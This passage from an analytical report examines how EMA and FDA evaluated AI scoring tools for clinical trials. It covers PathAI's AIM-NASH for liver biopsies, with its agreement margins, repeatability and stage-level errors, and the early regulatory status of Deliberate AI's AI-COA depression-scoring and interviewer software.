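The first reason is weak because the bands are arbitrary, as Landis and Koch acknowledged about theirs. The second is better because it relates the margin to how much results change when one pathologist replaces another. But neither reason shows how much disagreement a MASH trial can tolerate. Unaided pathologists had a kappa of only 0.30 for inflammation, so a tool could have scored almost a third lower and still passed.

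In an earlier study of 607 biopsies, the software scored fat without a pathologist, and its kappa with the panel was 0.045 lower than that of unaided pathologists. The confidence interval extended to a shortfall of 0.095, just inside the margin.

EMA then asked what would happen if the analysis included biopsies with missing scores. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) reports that the result for fat narrowly failed (p = 0.052) assuming every missing score was as unfavourable to the software as possible. In the larger final study, the software passed under the same assumption.

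### Repeating the score

When PathAI ran the software five times on the same images, the scores never changed. They changed somewhat when technicians scanned the same slides again, and more when different sites scanned them. The table shows how often two scores for the same slide matched exactly.

| Feature | Same scanner, different days | Different sites and scanners | Two unaided pathologists |
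|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 93% | 86% | 70% |
| Inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Scarring | 93% | 87% | 62% |

PathAI aimed to show agreement above 85%. It succeeded for all four features on the same scanner, but only for ballooning across sites. EMA accepted the results partly because a pathologist can ask for a new scan, and it limited the qualification to one scanner model.

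### Which pathologists should the software match?

PathAI relied heavily on Davison and colleagues' figures for human agreement to set its repeatability targets. EMA questioned this benchmark, which it thought might be a worst case because older studies had found better agreement. It eventually concluded that comparisons between studies were only a rough guide, and gave more weight to results from people and software scoring the same biopsies.

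Taking benchmarks from older studies is also risky because those studies may have calculated agreement differently. PathAI first told EMA that the older studies, like its own, had calculated kappa with linear weights. After EMA asked for written confirmation, PathAI corrected the claim in its second *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* in January 2024. The older studies had used quadratic weights, which tend to give higher values. In a comparison of two panels, the same scarring scores had a kappa of 0.82 with quadratic weights and 0.71 with linear ones. Part of AIM-NASH's apparent shortfall therefore came from the difference in weighting. EMA's published opinion still repeats PathAI's original claim.

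EMA also considered single pathologists the less relevant comparison, because many trials use a panel of three, which AIM-NASH with one pathologist would replace. PathAI therefore compared the assisted scores with the consensus of a second human panel. The assisted scores agreed slightly less with the reference panel than the second panel did, but the difference was within the margin. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

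### Errors that matter to a trial

EMA asked for results at each stage of scarring, which revealed a problem that was not visible in the overall kappa. Of the 170 biopsies the panel put at stage 1, assisted pathologists agreed with the panel on 35%, compared with 60% for unaided pathologists. The assisted pathologists put 77 of the 170 at stage 2 or 3, which could let those patients into trials meant for people with more scarring. Their average stage was almost the same as the panel's, so checking for an average offset would not have revealed the problem either.

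EMA then asked how this might affect a trial's results. PathAI compared biopsies from before and after treatment in about 340 patients. The panel found less scarring after treatment in 21% of patients. Assisted pathologists found it in 24%, as did unaided pathologists on average. EMA saw no relevant difference.

These similar totals are weak evidence of agreement about individual patients. Assisted pathologists agreed with the panel on whether a patient had improved in 78% of cases, and unaided pathologists in 79%. But a reader who decided that nobody had improved would also have agreed with the panel 79% of the time. The published rates imply a kappa of only about 0.4 with or without the software. Neither AIM-NASH nor a pathologist is therefore very good at detecting improved scarring, though AIM-NASH seems about as good as a pathologist.

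PathAI also used the software alone to rescore several completed trials. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the software's scores showed a significant benefit that the original pathologist's scores had not. In a trial of semaglutide, they showed a clearer relationship between dose and response but smaller effects at the lower doses. EMA found it reassuring that the changes went in both directions. However, a significant result is evidence of accuracy only if the drug is known to work.

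Another concern was that the final study included few biopsies from people with mild disease. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies had no scarring, and fewer than 1% had no inflammation, because MASH trials mostly enrol sicker patients. If future trials enrol people with milder disease, the existing results may not apply to them. PathAI promised to collect more biopsies from people with mild disease and monitor the software's performance on them.

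### What the pathologist may change

The EMA allows trials to use AIM-NASH to select patients and to measure results, but only as an aid to a pathologist. The pathologist checks that the sample is usable, reviews the slide and the software's scores, and accepts or rejects each score. The FDA likewise holds the pathologist fully responsible for the final interpretation.

Under the procedure that EMA reviewed, a pathologist must accept the software's score if they disagree with it by only one point. If they disagree by two points or more, a second pathologist reviews the biopsy, and if the two cannot agree, the first pathologist's score stands. In the final study, pathologists differed from the software by one point on 15% to 22% of biopsies, depending on the feature, and by two points on fewer than 2%. The software's score therefore nearly always stood, and its agreement with the panel was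 almost the same with or without a pathologist's review.

This rule also helps explain why assisted pathologists agreed almost perfectly with one another. On about 80 shared biopsies, their kappas ranged from 0.91 to 1, while kappas between unaided pathologists ranged from −0.05 to 0.74. Two pathologists who both have to accept the software's score will agree even when it is wrong. The much smaller rise in agreement with the panel is better evidence of accuracy.

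The EMA recognised that trials might rely mainly on the software. It advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on using the software's scores or human scores for the biopsies that pathologists reject.

The qualification covers only the current version of the software. Drug companies must report even minor changes to it when they apply for approval, and major changes may require a new qualification. EMA also warned that small changes could add up, and that changes in patients or scanning methods could reduce accuracy even if the software stays the same.

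### A depression score from a recording

The psychiatric case is much less advanced. AI-COA estimates scores on the HAM-D and Hamilton's separate anxiety scale from recordings of clinical interviews. Its maker, Deliberate AI, is the trading name of the company whose staff wrote the ADAPTS study. The language models in ADAPTS used transcripts, whereas AI-COA also uses facial expressions, voice, movement, pupil changes and vital signs, according to the company's description in Fierce Biotech's *FDA accepts first AI algorithm to drug development tool pilot*.

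In January 2024, the FDA (2024) announced that it had accepted the company's letter of intent into a programme for new kinds of drug development tools. This was the first of three steps. The company must next submit a qualification plan and then a full evidence package, on which the FDA will base its decision (Greenberg Traurig, *ISTAND Pilot Program Accepts First AI-Based Digital Health Technology*, 2024).

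Before accepting a letter of intent, the FDA considers whether the proposal has scientific merit, meets a need and is feasible. Acceptance does not mean the FDA has found the scores accurate.

At a scientific meeting in February 2026, Deliberate AI's chief executive, Marc Aafjes, said the company first wants trials to add AI-COA's score to a clinician's, and only later to replace the clinician (Aafjes, 2026, *Qualification of Depression and Anxiety AI-COA through ISTAND*).

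Averaging the two scores should raise reliability, but perhaps by less than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, because the clinician and the software both depend on the same interview. If the true scores have a variance of 70, errors from the interview add 10, and each rater's scoring errors add 20, either score alone has a reliability of 0.70. Averaging would raise this to 0.82 if all the errors were independent. Because both scores share the interview errors, averaging halves only the variance from scoring errors, and reliability rises to 0.78, which is still a useful improvement.

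Aafjes also claimed that AI-COA is more reliable than typical raters at trial sites. The company bases this claim on a pilot study that used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a program on part of a sample and tests it on the rest. Such a test does not show how well the program would work with patients and clinicians elsewhere.

### The trial of an AI interviewer

Deliberate AI is also testing whether software can conduct the interview itself. In a trial with Baylor College of Medicine (NCT06923995), the company plans to enrol 120 adults who score above 10 on the HAM-D and have recently started a new treatment or are about to. Aafjes described it as a non-inferiority trial. At the start and at follow-up, each patient has one interview with the software and one with a person. The order is random at the start and reversed at follow-up.

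The registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Expansion and Evaluation of AI-generated Clinical Assessment (AI-COA®)*, lists more modest aims, mainly to collect data to improve the scoring model and to compare the model's performance across demographic groups. The AI interviewer is only a pilot. If the company uses these patients' data to improve the model, it will need to test the improved version on other patients.

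The trial also excludes many people whose faces or voices might cause the software to make errors, including heavy smokers, people with chronic pain and people who have had certain cosmetic procedures. People who have recently taken antipsychotics, stimulants or drugs such as benzodiazepines cannot take part either. These exclusions make sense in an early test, but many patients with depression take such drugs, so the results may not apply to them.

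Aafjes expected results in the first quarter of 2026, and the trial's estimated completion date was 28 February. However, PlainTrial still listed the trial as recruiting in June, as did TrialX's *Expansion and Evaluation of AI-generated Clinical Assessment (AI-COA®)* in late July. The company does not appear to have published results by early December. AI-COA still seems to be at the letter-of-intent stage with the FDA, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA ISTAND Program* (2026), which was updated in November.

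Qualification probably won't happen soon. A second study, of 150 people over 12 weeks, is meant to test whether AI-COA is consistent and can detect changes in symptoms, but Syfrah lists it as not yet recruiting. As of early 2026, enrolment in the main validation study was at least a year away, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Pivotal U.S. Clinical Validation of AI-COA® for Depression and Anxiety*. For comparison, PathAI waited more than five and a half years from its first letter of intent to the FDA to qualification.

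### From biopsies to interviews

AIM-NASH is a useful precedent for symptom scales because biopsy scores also lack an independent source of truth. Regulators accepted a panel of experts as the reference, and they accepted that the software was good enough if it agreed with the panel about as closely as single experts did. EMA also wanted to know how using the software would change which patients entered trials and what the trials found, so it did not treat the human benchmark as sufficient.

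Researchers could use much the same method to test software that scores recorded interviews. A panel of clinicians would provide reference ratings for a large set of recordings, and individual clinicians and the software would score the same recordings. However, the AIM-NASH decision is not evidence that a kappa margin of 0.1 would suit the HAM-D. It covers one fixed version of one program that works with a pathologist, so it is also not evidence for language models in general or for software that rates patients without a clinician.

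A recorded interview, like a biopsy slide, is the same for everyone who examines it. Unlike the slide, it contains only what the interviewer drew out of the patient, so even a large panel cannot make up for a question the interviewer did not ask.

An AI interviewer is even harder to test because each interview produces new answers. Reversing the order of the interviews balances any order effect, but it does not show whether the software and a clinician differ more than two clinicians would. To test that, some patients would need interviews with two clinicians, with the same gap between them as between the clinician's and the software's interviews.
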